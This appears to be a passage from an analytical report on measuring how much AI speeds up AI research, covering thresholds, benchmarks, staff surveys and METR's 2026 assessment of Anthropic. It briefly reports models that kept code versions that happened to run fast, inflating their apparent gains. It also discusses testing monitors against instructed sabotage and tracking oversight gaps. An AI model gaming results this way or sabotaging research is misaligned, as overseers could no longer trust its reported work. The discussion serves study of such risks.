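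If these uses of AI count, developers may have crossed a twofold threshold years ago. Suppose that companies needed older models to write problems and grade answers in order to train the first reasoning models, and that any other method would have been less than half as fast. The older models would then have more than doubled the pace of progress, even though they gave researchers little help with their daily work. The 2024 break would count as an acceleration caused by AI, so requiring AI to be the cause would no longer prevent the break from triggering the threshold.

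Training practices also differ between developers. Suppose two developers make equally rapid progress with AI. One pays people to write and grade most of its training data and would keep 80% of its pace without AI. The other uses models for that work and would keep 30%. AI speeds up the first by a factor of 1.25 and the second by a factor of 3.3, so only the second has crossed a threefold threshold. Yet people may direct the research to the same extent at both.

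One reply is to leave AI in the training process, where models write problems and grade answers, and remove it only from work that employees would otherwise do, such as writing code, running experiments and analysing results. The developer would then estimate how much faster its staff would have to work to make the same progress without AI. It could test part of this estimate by giving AI tools to some engineers but not others.

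A measure based on employees' usual work makes the comparison much clearer and fits the ordinary idea of automating research better, but it could miss an important kind of acceleration. Suppose a model is only moderately useful to engineers but can create huge numbers of training environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic scoring. If those environments lead to a better model, and that model creates better environments, progress could accelerate rapidly while the staff's own work hardly speeds up. The measure would leave out most of this acceleration because no employee would have built so many environments by hand.

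It can also be unclear which work employees would otherwise do. If a company's staff used to write practice problems by hand, a model that takes over the task has automated some of their work, but at a company that has always used models for this, the same activity is part of training. Anthropic's requirement that a doubling be substantially due to "the automation of research and/or engineering" could be read either way.

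A developer could guard against missed cases by adding a second test. It might act if AI doubles the effective speed of its staff, or if overall progress becomes 1.5 times as fast for any reason. The second test would catch a surge caused by better training environments, but on Epoch's central estimate, the 2024 break would also have triggered it.

### What a shared baseline would have to specify

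To share a baseline, developers would need to agree on which kind of progress to measure, over what period and with which tests. The tests should include some tasks that developers don't train their models to do. Developers would also have to count internal models the same way before and after the speed-up, and decide whether training data and grades produced by AI belong in the baseline. One option is to imagine staff working only with the AI that was publicly available on a fixed date, such as January 2023. This would give every company the same reference point, although fewer and fewer people would remember how to work that way.

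The hardest choice is whose past progress to use as the baseline. If it is the pace of the world's best models, a new company has a baseline from its first day. Epoch has measured that pace at 14 points a year since September 2024. Against it, Meta's recovery between Llama 4 and Muse Spark would be a 1.4-fold speed-up rather than a tripling.

But with a shared baseline, a threshold defined as a multiple becomes a fixed rate. If the baseline is 14 points a year, a threshold of three times the baseline is 42 points a year for every company. If a small developer's pace tripled from 5 points a year to 15 because its AI had started to improve itself, the developer would be barely above the baseline. To notice that change, an assessor would still have to compare the developer with its own past.

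## Whether developers' measurements track acceleration and risk

Even with an agreed baseline, a developer still has to measure its current pace. Most of the figures that developers publish measure something else, such as test scores, success rates, lines of code or staff opinions. Linking test scores to a danger threshold, for example, requires assuming that a model with high scores will succeed at real research tasks, that its success will make the people who use it more productive, that their productivity will raise the whole company's output, that the extra output will lead to better models sooner, and that faster progress will increase the risk. If any of these assumptions is wrong, even a large gain in test scores is a poor guide to danger.

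### From benchmark scores to real tasks

Benchmarks are cheap to run and easy to repeat, but AI research benchmarks mostly cover software engineering. Chan and colleagues point out that real research has vaguer goals, takes longer and requires coordination between projects. Some test problems come from public websites, so the answers may have been in a model's training data. Most benchmarks, like Davidson's test of research tasks, don't measure the help a model gives people.

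In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He used the 80% time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. Horizons estimated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's.

Both sides of this comparison are uncertain. Naam, who argues against forecasts of imminent superintelligence, converted scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index into time horizons, and the companies' figures depend on which tasks their staff gave to AI. But any errors would have to be enormous to explain a 33-fold gap.

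METR (2026) tried a test closer to real research, using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It gave AI agents large budgets to improve on the contest's 78th record, a training run of about 86 seconds. It also interviewed two prolific contributors, whose answers implied that people need about 16 hours of work for each 1% improvement, or about $2,400 at $150 an hour.

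METR then calculated each agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people would achieve as much as the agent. The agent is the better buy only below that budget. METR estimated the horizons at between zero and $3,000 after more than $10,000 of spending. For $3,000, people would improve the training time by a little over 1%, so even the best agents outperformed people only on small gains.

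Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, seemed to make progress during their runs, but the gains disappeared when METR retested their final code, because the models had kept the versions that happened to run fast. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, though METR thought the contest's maintainer would accept only about 70% of them. The test covers only agents working alone, and METR notes that people working with agents might do much better. METR also doesn't know whether the companies had trained their models on this contest.

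### What developers publish

Developers' records of everyday work avoid the artificiality of benchmarks, but turning them into a speed-up factor takes assumptions that the records can't confirm.

Anthropic's automation index, on which the share of work led by Claude rose to 26% in August 2026, is compatible with very different speed-ups. If people would have spent 26% of their hours on that work, and Claude now does it in no time while people do the rest as before, the research takes 74% as long, a speed-up of 1.35. But Claude also collaborated in most of the remaining work. If that doubled people's speed on the remaining work overall, the speed-up would be 2.7. And if Claude mostly leads tasks that nobody would have bothered with before, those tasks may add almost nothing to the pace.

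Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. A model might rate the work of its own family too highly, or overlook what people contributed in meetings that left no written record. If a company changes the rating model between two readings, part of any rise in the ratings may come from that change. People could rate a random sample of the same records to show how large these errors are.

OpenAI has published more detail in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) and in a second report of the same name in November. The company estimates how often its coding agents complete the tasks that researchers give them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13%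 to 35%.

The averages hide large differences between kinds of work. The figures below come from Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) and the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Task | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
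| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing software to run and serve models | 25% |

OpenAI warns that part of the improvement since March may reflect changes in what researchers delegate. Suppose researchers gave agents equal numbers of monitoring tasks and serving-software tasks. At the rates in the table, agents would succeed at 52% of them. If researchers then delegated four monitoring tasks for every serving-software task, the success rate would rise to 68% with no improvement in the model. Researchers may also give better models harder work, which holds the success rate down while the agents become more useful.

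A success rate also doesn't show how much time the agents save. Suppose a researcher delegates a three-hour task, spends half an hour writing instructions and checking the result, and does the whole task herself if the agent fails. At a 23% success rate, the task takes her 2.8 hours on average. At 46%, it takes 2.1 hours, so she works 1.4 times as fast. If the instructions and checking take an hour instead, she is slower with the agent at 23% and only 1.15 times as fast at 46%. OpenAI reported in September that more than half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

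Other figures measure how much AI the company uses. In October, agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, 11 times as much as in May. This shows that researchers find agents worth running, but a day an agent spends on a failed experiment adds as much to the total as a day that leads to a discovery.

OpenAI's staff surveys come closer to measuring speed. The company asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its compute. If six people with agents are as productive as ten without, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive.

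Together, the two answers imply that agents make research about 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast, under Whitfill and Wu's production function with an elasticity of substitution between 0.5 and 1. This is an illustration, not OpenAI's estimate. It assumes that the two medians describe the same team, that agents help only by adding labour, and that staff can judge such a trade accurately. If those assumptions hold, OpenAI was far from a threefold pace, even though its researchers valued the agents highly.

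OpenAI also asked researchers to choose between its newest internal model and a mid-career human engineer equipped with a 2024 model. Of the 28 who answered, 27 chose the new model, Infobae reports. The question closely matches OpenAI's High level, so the answers are useful evidence about that threshold, but they don't measure how much faster the researchers work.

Chan and colleagues cite Google's parent company, Alphabet, for the claim that AI generates half of Google's new code. If coding takes a fifth of a researcher's time and AI does half of it without taking any of her time, she saves a tenth of her time and works about 1.1 times as fast. If she uses the saved time to check the AI's code, she doesn't speed up at all. The same share could also reflect much larger gains if AI writes code for experiments that she would never have had time to code herself. So a developer that reports a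 higher share of AI-written code than Google isn't necessarily speeding up more.

### Trials and surveys of uplift

A randomised trial can measure uplift directly, because chance decides when people can use AI. METR ran one in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers, randomly allowing or forbidding AI on each task. The models of the time slowed the developers down, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). The developers thought AI had helped, and on average they overestimated its effect on their time by 40 percentage points.

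Those models are long out of date, so the slowdown isn't evidence about current agents. The misjudgement matters more because staff surveys depend on the same kind of judgement. People may have become better at estimating AI's effect since then, but whether they have needs testing too.

METR's follow-up trial suggested that newer models do speed developers up, though METR now considers this kind of trial unreliable. Some developers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the trial, because they expected AI to help a lot and didn't want to work without it. So the true speed-up was probably larger than the trial found.

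Many developers also run several agents at once, which makes the time per task a misleading measure of productivity. Suppose a developer needs an hour for a task without AI. With four agents working in parallel, she finishes four tasks in two hours. Each task takes twice as long from start to finish, so a trial that times tasks would record a slowdown, even though she gets twice as much done.

Surveys avoid these problems because nobody has to give up AI. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and doctoral students, and 48 founders and managers. It asked separately how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI (speed) and how much more useful their work had become (value).

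The median worker reported a threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in value, depending on how METR phrased the question. To explain the difference, METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive display of her data. Building it by hand would have taken far longer, but the display may not matter much to her project. A company that asked only about speed could conclude that it had made a threefold gain even if the value of its staff's work had less than doubled.

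Even the lower figures are open to doubt. METR recruited most participants through code-sharing sites, academic directories and its own contacts, and only about 2% of the people it emailed took part. Participants thought that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around the time the trial found a slowdown, though the people in the trial did different work. METR's own staff, who know about the trial, reported the smallest gains. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change.

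METR recommends that companies tracking the automation of AI research ask about value rather than speed. It also suggests asking managers, who decide which AI tools are worth paying for and may judge them more soberly than the people who use them.

Anthropic's surveys show how much such details matter. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's review, published in May, found that the evidence did not adequately support this conclusion. METR criticised the staff survey's sample size, question wording and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one.

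Fewer than 20 people took part in the surveys that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, so a single answer could shift a result by more than 5 percentage points. For the later Claude Mythos Preview, 4 of 18 respondents thought that the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the tools around it. Even if those 18 were a random sample of Anthropic's researchers, the share who held that view could plausibly have been between 6% and 48%. The four might also have been the respondents who knew the model best.

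METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. But a developer can't use such evidence for safety decisions it makes before a release, and public reports would be slow to reveal automation inside a company.

### From more output to faster progress

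When AI makes individual researchers more productive, their company's output may not rise by as much because, as OpenAI notes, the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any other month since the company began counting in January 2025. But the company's compute had also grown considerably, so the increase may have come from the added compute rather than from AI's help.

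Companies can also gain from AI in ways that measures of individual researchers miss. OpenAI's researchers ask for help less often in one of the company's main internal technical support channels, and one team has stopped holding its help sessions because so few people came. The staff who used to answer questions can now do other work. A survey that asks researchers about their own speed would leave out the time that AI saves their colleagues.

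It is also unclear how much AI contributes to the ideas behind new models. OpenAI asked researchers who had worked on GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, where the main ideas came from. Pre-training researchers credited people with all the main ideas for the earlier model. For the later one, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, and one said Codex had identified key insights. Researchers working on later stages of training and on safety monitoring credited people with every main idea for both models. These are recollections from a few people, but they suggest that AI still mostly carried out ideas.

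Progress is easier to see in capabilities indices than in any measure of work. OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year on its internal index since August 2025, compared with 14 points a year for the leading models on Epoch AI's index. That would be a speed-up of only 1.17 times, and even this small difference may not be real because the two indices use different benchmarks. These figures show no clear acceleration to match the elevenfold growth in agents' running time between May and October. But it may be too early to expect one, because models released in the autumn depend partly on research from many months before.

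Chan and colleagues suggest measuring how much less compute a developer needs each year to reach the same performance. This measure tracks software progress more closely than a capabilities index does, though precise estimates may require training models that the developer would never use. It also misses advances that raise the best achievable performance. The compute needed to score 50% on a test could keep falling while nobody manages to score above 75%.

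OpenAI has proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a way to compare developers. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes the idea but objects that it measures only pre-training. On OpenAI's chart, GPT-5.2 scores about the same as GPT-4, although it came almost three years later, because most of OpenAI's progress between them came from later stages of training. A threshold based only on perplexity would have missed almost all of that progress. The scores also depend on the training data and on how each model divides text into pieces, so a difference between two companies' scores may not reflect a difference in their models' abilities.

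### When equal acceleration brings unequal risk

Suppose AI has doubled the pace of progress at two developers, and agents at each make 2,000 changes a day to its research code. One change in 1,000 has a serious flaw, or two a day at each developer. The first developer's checks catch 95% of these flaws and the second's catch 80%, so over a year about 37 get through at the first and 146 at the second.

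Chan and colleagues' metrics for the oversight gap are meant to reveal such differences. A company would randomly sample AI-written code, analyses of experiments and records of training runs. It would note how closely anyone had reviewed each item, what flaws were found, and when. The proportion of flawed items would show whether oversight keeps up as the volume of work grows. But a company counts only the flaws it finds, so poor checking can make the work look better than it is.

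Companies could also instruct a model to sabotage research in a closed test environment and count how often their monitoring catches it. This shows how well the monitoring works against the kinds of sabotage the testers thought of, but not whether a model would attempt sabotage without instructions. To learn that, companies would have to record real incidents. A rise in incidents might mean that models had become more dangerous or that monitoring had improved, so the two metrics are more useful together.

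Another sign is how much time researchers spend reviewing AI's work, which software could record. If agents make twice as many changes and review time stays the same, each change gets half as much human attention. That may be fine if automated checks are reliable, which the sabotage tests would help establish. Companies could also list the actions that agents may take without approval. An agent that can start a large training run on its own creates a different risk from one that has to ask, even if both speed up research equally.

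How a developer allocates compute can show changes in risk that are not visible in its overall pace of research. On 7 August 2026, after finding early evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI restricted work on the model to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the compute used for reinforcement learning on models of Astra's class fell by 59.2%. Researchers moved much of their work to other models, whose share rose enough to offset about 85% of the fall. Total use hardly changed, but much less of it went to the models that OpenAI was most worried about.

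Chan and colleagues also want companies to compare progress in safety research and capabilities research. A company could test its models on tasks from both fields, or ask safety teams and other teams separately how much AI helps them. TechRadar reports that documented contributions to safety and alignment at OpenAI grew by 77% between January and September 2026, as the company hired people and existing staff changed focus. This figure measures effort rather than results. If AI doubled the pace of capabilities research over the same period, safety research would fall behind despite the 77% increase, unless AI also made safety work more productive.

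### Incentives to report high or low

Reporting a large contribution from AI can help a company attract customers, investors and staff, but it can also alarm the public and, once the company has adopted a danger threshold, oblige it to pay for stronger safeguards. Chan and colleagues expect companies to publish strong benchmark results readily and to omit weak ones or report them selectively. Evidence that people still add a lot to AI's work could make agents harder to market, while evidence that AI does better alone could raise fears of unemployment or runaway acceleration. To protect their reputations, individual researchers may also understate AI's part in important decisions.

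Some of the most useful figures are commercially sensitive. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend that governments set up confidential reporting of incidents, compute use and AI's role in major decisions, perhaps publishing only industry totals. Totals would help the public follow the general trend, but someone outside a company needs to see its individual figures to tell whether it has crossed its threshold.

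### How to validate a measurement

A developer can test its measurements before relying on them. The procedure below combines suggestions from METR and from Chan and colleagues with ordinary experimental practice.

The developer would first write down which kind of progress it is measuring, the baseline, the tests and the compute it plans to use, and then predict how fast its models will improve. If its models have been gaining 14 points a year on a capabilities index, and its surveys and task records suggest that AI has made aggregate progress 1.5 times as fast, it should predict a gain of 21 points over the next year and give that prediction to an outside reviewer. Otherwise, once the results are in, it could choose whichever test or baseline gives the most convenient answer.

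It would then use several measures with different weaknesses. Three surveys of the same researchers may agree because the researchers make the same mistake each time. METR found moderate agreement between answers to its different questions about value, but warns that this doesn't show whether people's perceptions match reality. A stronger combination would include managers' estimates, success on a set of tasks that researchers can't change, and the compute needed to reach a given performance.

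At least one measure should come from a trial that withholds AI. Withdrawing it from whole teams for a month would avoid the problems of timing single tasks, because the company could compare everything the teams achieved. METR suggests a version for individuals, in which a company asks people what they would accept in exchange for losing their AI tools, then removes the tools from some of them. People would have a reason to answer carefully if they knew they might lose the tools.

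Such a trial would be expensive and still imprecise. Suppose a company withdraws AI from 20 of its 40 research teams, and a typical team's output is above or below the average by a factor of about 1.65. If the teams with AI achieve twice as much, the company can be reasonably sure only that the true factor is between about 1.5 and 2.7. A month is also short for research, and people used to working with AI may do worse without it at first than they would after some practice. The trial could show that AI helps a great deal, but not whether the company had crossed a twofold threshold.

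Outside reviewers should have access to the underlying records, because nobody could have known from a summary of Anthropic's staff survey that one apparently negative answer was actually missing. Reviewers should also be able to rate a random sample of tasks themselves, test unreleased models and publish any disagreements with the company.

The last step is to compare the predictions with later progress, preferably on an index that the developer doesn't control, such as Epoch AI's. This takes time, because after nine months, models improving by 21 points a year would be only about five points ahead of models improving by 14. Epoch's 90% range for a single model can be that wide, as it is for OpenAI's o1-mini. After two years the difference would be 14 points, which is much easier to detect. If the developer used more compute than planned, it would have to adjust for that before attributing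 the gain to AI.

The comparison comes too late to warn anyone about the period it covers, but it can make quicker measurements, such as surveys, more trustworthy. If a survey suggested a threefold speed-up and progress was actually only 1.5 times as fast, the developer would know to discount the next survey. The right discount may change as AI takes over new kinds of research, so the developer would have to repeat the comparison with each generation of models.

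## A test case: METR's assessment of Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic let an outside organization, METR, carry out part of such a check. METR published the results on 5 November in two documents. One assesses how much AI was speeding up research at the company, and the other reviews what Anthropic had written on the subject in its August risk report.

### What METR could examine

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny reports that the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and held about 15 interviews with staff. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data.

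METR saw records of most of what goes into a new model. METR's list of these records, which Mowshowitz reproduces, includes benchmark scores for internal models, training compute, gains in algorithmic efficiency, headcount, code output and spending on AI agents. METR also saw staff surveys and forecasts for a future model. The records covered three recent models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and reports that the last of them finished training in September or October, while METR was still working on its assessment.

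Two Anthropic employees worked with METR throughout the assessment. They collected data, ran analyses and commented on drafts of the reasoning. METR believes these two knew more than anyone else at the company about measuring the acceleration. Outsiders would have struggled to interpret the records without such help, but some of the analysis therefore came from the company under assessment.

The interviews followed an agreed scope that excluded particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic refused to share information in a few cases. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received permission to use the unreleased models. METR therefore had to rely on Anthropic's records of how well those models performed.

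### Twice the old pace, within wide limits

METR's two main estimates are easy to confuse because they are almost the same size. One is a measurement on AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that, at that rate, the company gained as much in a year as in the previous two, from October 2023 to October 2025.

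The other estimate is METR's judgement that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. This judgement draws on the index, interviews and non-public evidence. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3, though it did not use a formula to produce that range. Most of the staff on the project accepted the twofold figure, but some did not.

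METR had reasons to expect a smaller change, which appear in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the opening of METR's report. New improvements become harder to find, and progress depends on growing compute, so a marked acceleration would probably require a remarkable increase in some other input. METR concluded that AI labour was probably such an input.

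The confidence interval on the index understates the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only errors in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption METR had to make about how hard the test questions are. Suppose a model's score on a benchmark rises from 40% to 80%. If most of the questions are about equally difficult, a small gain in ability could be enough to solve many more of them. If they range from easy to very hard, the same rise requires a much larger gain. Under different assumptions about difficulty, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

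| Estimate | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Index growth, Anthropic's models | 1.9× | 1.5–2.8× (95% confidence interval) |
| The same, under other assumptions about the tests | None given | 1.1–2.9× |
| Index growth, models from all developers | 1.4× | None given |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2× | 1.3× or 3× would not surprise METR |
| Staff's estimates of their own speed | About 12× | None given |

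METR lists further reasons why it could be wrong in either direction. The index mostly covers tasks with checkable answers, so it may overstate the improvement in less tidy work. But the index has also sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects, and some of the growth rates METR examined had recently risen again. Readers can't tell how much weight each reason deserves, since much of the relevant evidence is secret.

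The twelvefold figure comes from informal Slack polls in which Anthropic staff voted with emoji on how much faster the company's best internal model made their own work. The average was double what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. Infobae reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

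Still, even if the staff's answers in the polls were accurate, METR's estimate of a twofold pace could be right too. Under the production function from the discussion of computing power, with a labour share of one half, twelve times the research labour would make software progress 1.8 times as fast if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, and 3.5 times as fast if it is 1. For a developer that gets half of its normal progress from compute, aggregate progress would then be 1.4 to 2.2 times as fast.

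### How the estimate changed with newer models

The published estimates of the speed-up rose quickly in the autumn of 2026. In September, Anthropic gave an estimate of at least 1.5 in the system card (the technical and safety document that accompanies a model) for Claude Opus 5.5. By early October, it had given an estimate of 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR estimated 1.9 a month later.

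Each figure covers a slightly different set of models over a slightly different period, so together they don't show that the pace rose from 1.5 to 1.9 in six weeks. The September figure was also a minimum, so the central estimate may have been higher all along. METR attributes the difference between 1.7 and 1.9 to its use of newer, unreleased models.

A few points on the index can make such a difference because the period since October 2025 is so short. Suppose Anthropic's models used to gain 10 points a year, and its released models gained 17 in the past year, a speed-up of 1.7. If an unreleased model scores two points higher at the end of that year, the speed-up becomes 1.9. A two-point error in one recent model's score could therefore matter almost as much as several months of additional data.

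Brinsa reports that the unreleased models also strengthened the case for a lasting acceleration rather than a single jump. METR dated each model by the day it became available to most Anthropic employees. This doesn't make progress look artificially faster as long as METR dated the older models the same way.

The 1.7 in Haiku 5.5's system card describes Anthropic's pace, which would have been the same if the company had never released the model. Haiku 5.5 is small and inexpensive. In a test of multi-stage cyber operations, a pre-release version completed 3.3% of the challenges, compared with 67.6% for Opus 5.5, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026). Someone who tested only Haiku 5.5 would have found nothing to suggest that Anthropic was accelerating.

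### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. It calls this judgement substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the acceleration.

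METR found two years of progress in one year and an 80% contribution from AI, but the 80% applies only to the end of that year. METR thinks that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and that AI's share grew over time. If AI's share rose steadily from 40% to 80% over the year, for example, AI would have caused only about 60% of the year's extra progress.

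METR was confident that Anthropic had not simply begun to increase its training compute more quickly, but training compute excludes the compute that researchers use for experiments. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that faster researchers can make use of more experiments, so Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to expand its experiment compute as AI made its staff more productive. He calculates that counting this expansion separately reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

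He uses a model from Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If research labour and experiment compute both triple, software progress triples too. Tripling labour alone would make software progress 3^0.55 ≈ 1.8 times as fast, which is about two fifths of that increase. Tripling compute alone would make it 1.6 times as fast, or about a third of the increase. The remaining quarter appears only when both grow together, so it can't be attributed to either one alone.

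Whether Tadepalli's objection succeeds depends on the question. If Anthropic bought the additional chips because AI had made them more useful, then without AI it would have had neither the labour nor the chips, and AI is responsible for the whole increase in this example. But if the question is how much faster a company could go with the same AI and no new chips, the answer is 1.8 times, well short of threefold. These are both reasonable definitions of AI-driven self-improvement, but they give quite different answers. Lorica (2026) writes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's findings bring the question of what counts as such self-improvement into sharper focus.

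### From aggregate progress to software progress

METR's estimate is of aggregate progress, while Davidson's danger line is a tripling of software progress. The conversion below is an illustration, not METR's calculation.

Suppose compute and software had contributed equally to Anthropic's earlier progress, and compute has kept growing at its old rate. As in the earlier example, software progress must then triple for aggregate progress to double. If AI caused only 80% of the acceleration, AI alone would have raised aggregate progress to 1.8 times its old pace. Software progress would then be 2.6 times as fast, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 2.6 = 1.8.

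| Aggregate speed-up | Software speed-up | Software speed-up from AI alone, at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3× (low end of METR's judgement) | 1.6× | 1.5× |
| 1.4× (index with all developers' models) | 1.8× | 1.6× |
| 1.9× (index with Anthropic's models) | 2.8× | 2.4× |
| 2× (METR's overall judgement) | 3× | 2.6× |
| 3× (high end of METR's judgement) | 5× | 4.2× |

METR's overall judgement puts Anthropic exactly at a threefold threshold if every cause counts, and below it if only AI's contribution counts. The index alone puts Anthropic just below the threshold either way. But the range from 1.6 to 5 is too wide for METR's evidence to establish which side Anthropic is on.

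The estimated speedup in software progress depends heavily on the assumption that compute and software contributed equally. If two thirds of Anthropic's earlier progress came from compute, a doubling in the rate of aggregate progress implies that software progress became four times as fast, or 3.4 times counting only AI's share. If compute supplied 40%, as in Anthropic's 2025 estimates for leading models, the figures are 2.7 and 2.3.

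METR's finding on training compute supports the assumption that compute growth didn't speed up, but it doesn't rule out a slowdown. If Anthropic's compute had been growing at half its old rate, software progress would have had to be 3.5 times as fast as before to double the overall pace of progress.

The least certain assumption is that each doubling of effective compute adds the same number of index points. Newer training methods may be especially good at raising scores on the kinds of tasks in the index. If each doubling now added 20% more points than before, index growth of 1.9 times would correspond to aggregate progress of only about 1.6 times and software progress of 2.2 times.

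Davidson's baseline (2020–23) is also older than METR's. If software was already improving faster by 2024, Anthropic's speed-up against Davidson's baseline is larger than the table shows.

### The dispute over Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of aggregate progress, so METR's estimate of "about twice" makes it hard to tell whether the company has crossed it. Anthropic had already come close to that figure in August. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic wrote in the public version of its August risk report that AI assistance made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the research was going twice as fast as it would without AI. *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a blog post about the 186-page report, adds that Anthropic's data showed its models improving at an increasing rate, but not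 yet at double the pace from before AI assistance.

METR read a private version that gave a less definite answer. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR used figures from the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

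Anthropic's public statement accurately reported its central estimate. But that estimate was uncertain by several tenths in either direction, so the difference between 1.97 and the threshold of 2 was too small to be meaningful. A reader of the public version could easily have thought the company was still some way from the threshold. If the estimate had been equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold would have been almost one half. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high, which makes the chance somewhat lower but still substantial.

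In its companion review, METR therefore found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but describes the assessment as her colleagues' work, went further. After reading it alongside Anthropic's policy, she wrote that the company appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

The matter is less clear from METR's numbers than that suggests, because Anthropic meets the policy's threshold only if its pace is double both its fastest past pace without significant AI help and the pace it would now expect without AI. Suppose the current pace is exactly twice the old pace and AI caused 80% of the acceleration. Without AI, Anthropic would then be progressing at 1.2 times the old pace. Its actual pace is only 2 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.7 times that, so it meets the first condition but not the second. If AI's share stayed at 80%, the company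 would have to reach about 2.7 times the old pace to meet both.

There are two good replies on Cotra's side. First, the 80% is a guess, and if AI caused the whole acceleration, the two baselines are the same and Anthropic meets both conditions at a twofold pace. Second, the policy also counts a doubling that the company expects. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress within 12 months, and AI's share of the work has been growing. A company in that position could reasonably expect to meet the second condition soon, even if it had not done so in October. METR adds that its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, so it isn't confident that none exist.

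On the day METR published its assessment, Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for applying the company's scaling policy, replied that he agreed with many of the findings. In his post, which ETV Bharat reprinted, he acknowledged that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but thought the size of the effect was hard to determine. He did not say whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. He promised that within weeks the company would publish its own analysis of its research pace, including where it stood under the policy, along with new safety and security measures.

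In its November stock-market filing, Anthropic reached the same conclusion as Cotra. It relied on expected progress, which fits the calculation above, where the pace observed in October falls short of one of the two baselines. In August, the company had narrowly reached the opposite conclusion.

### What the redactions keep from outsiders

METR wrote a report of about 100 pages. Under the terms of the assessment, Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication. METR could disclose any removals and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. It could also publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. Some of the redactions are hard to describe without revealing what they cover.

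Anthropic told METR it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers accelerate. McCandlish gave the same reason in his post and added that the details were commercially sensitive. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster," which would worsen the risks that worry METR.

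This reason is serious, because if a way of using AI agents had doubled a company's pace, a full account of it would be valuable to every competitor. But the same reason could justify hiding almost anything useful about automated research, and the company that benefits from the secrecy decides how far it extends. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, which gave it commercial reasons for caution unrelated to safety.

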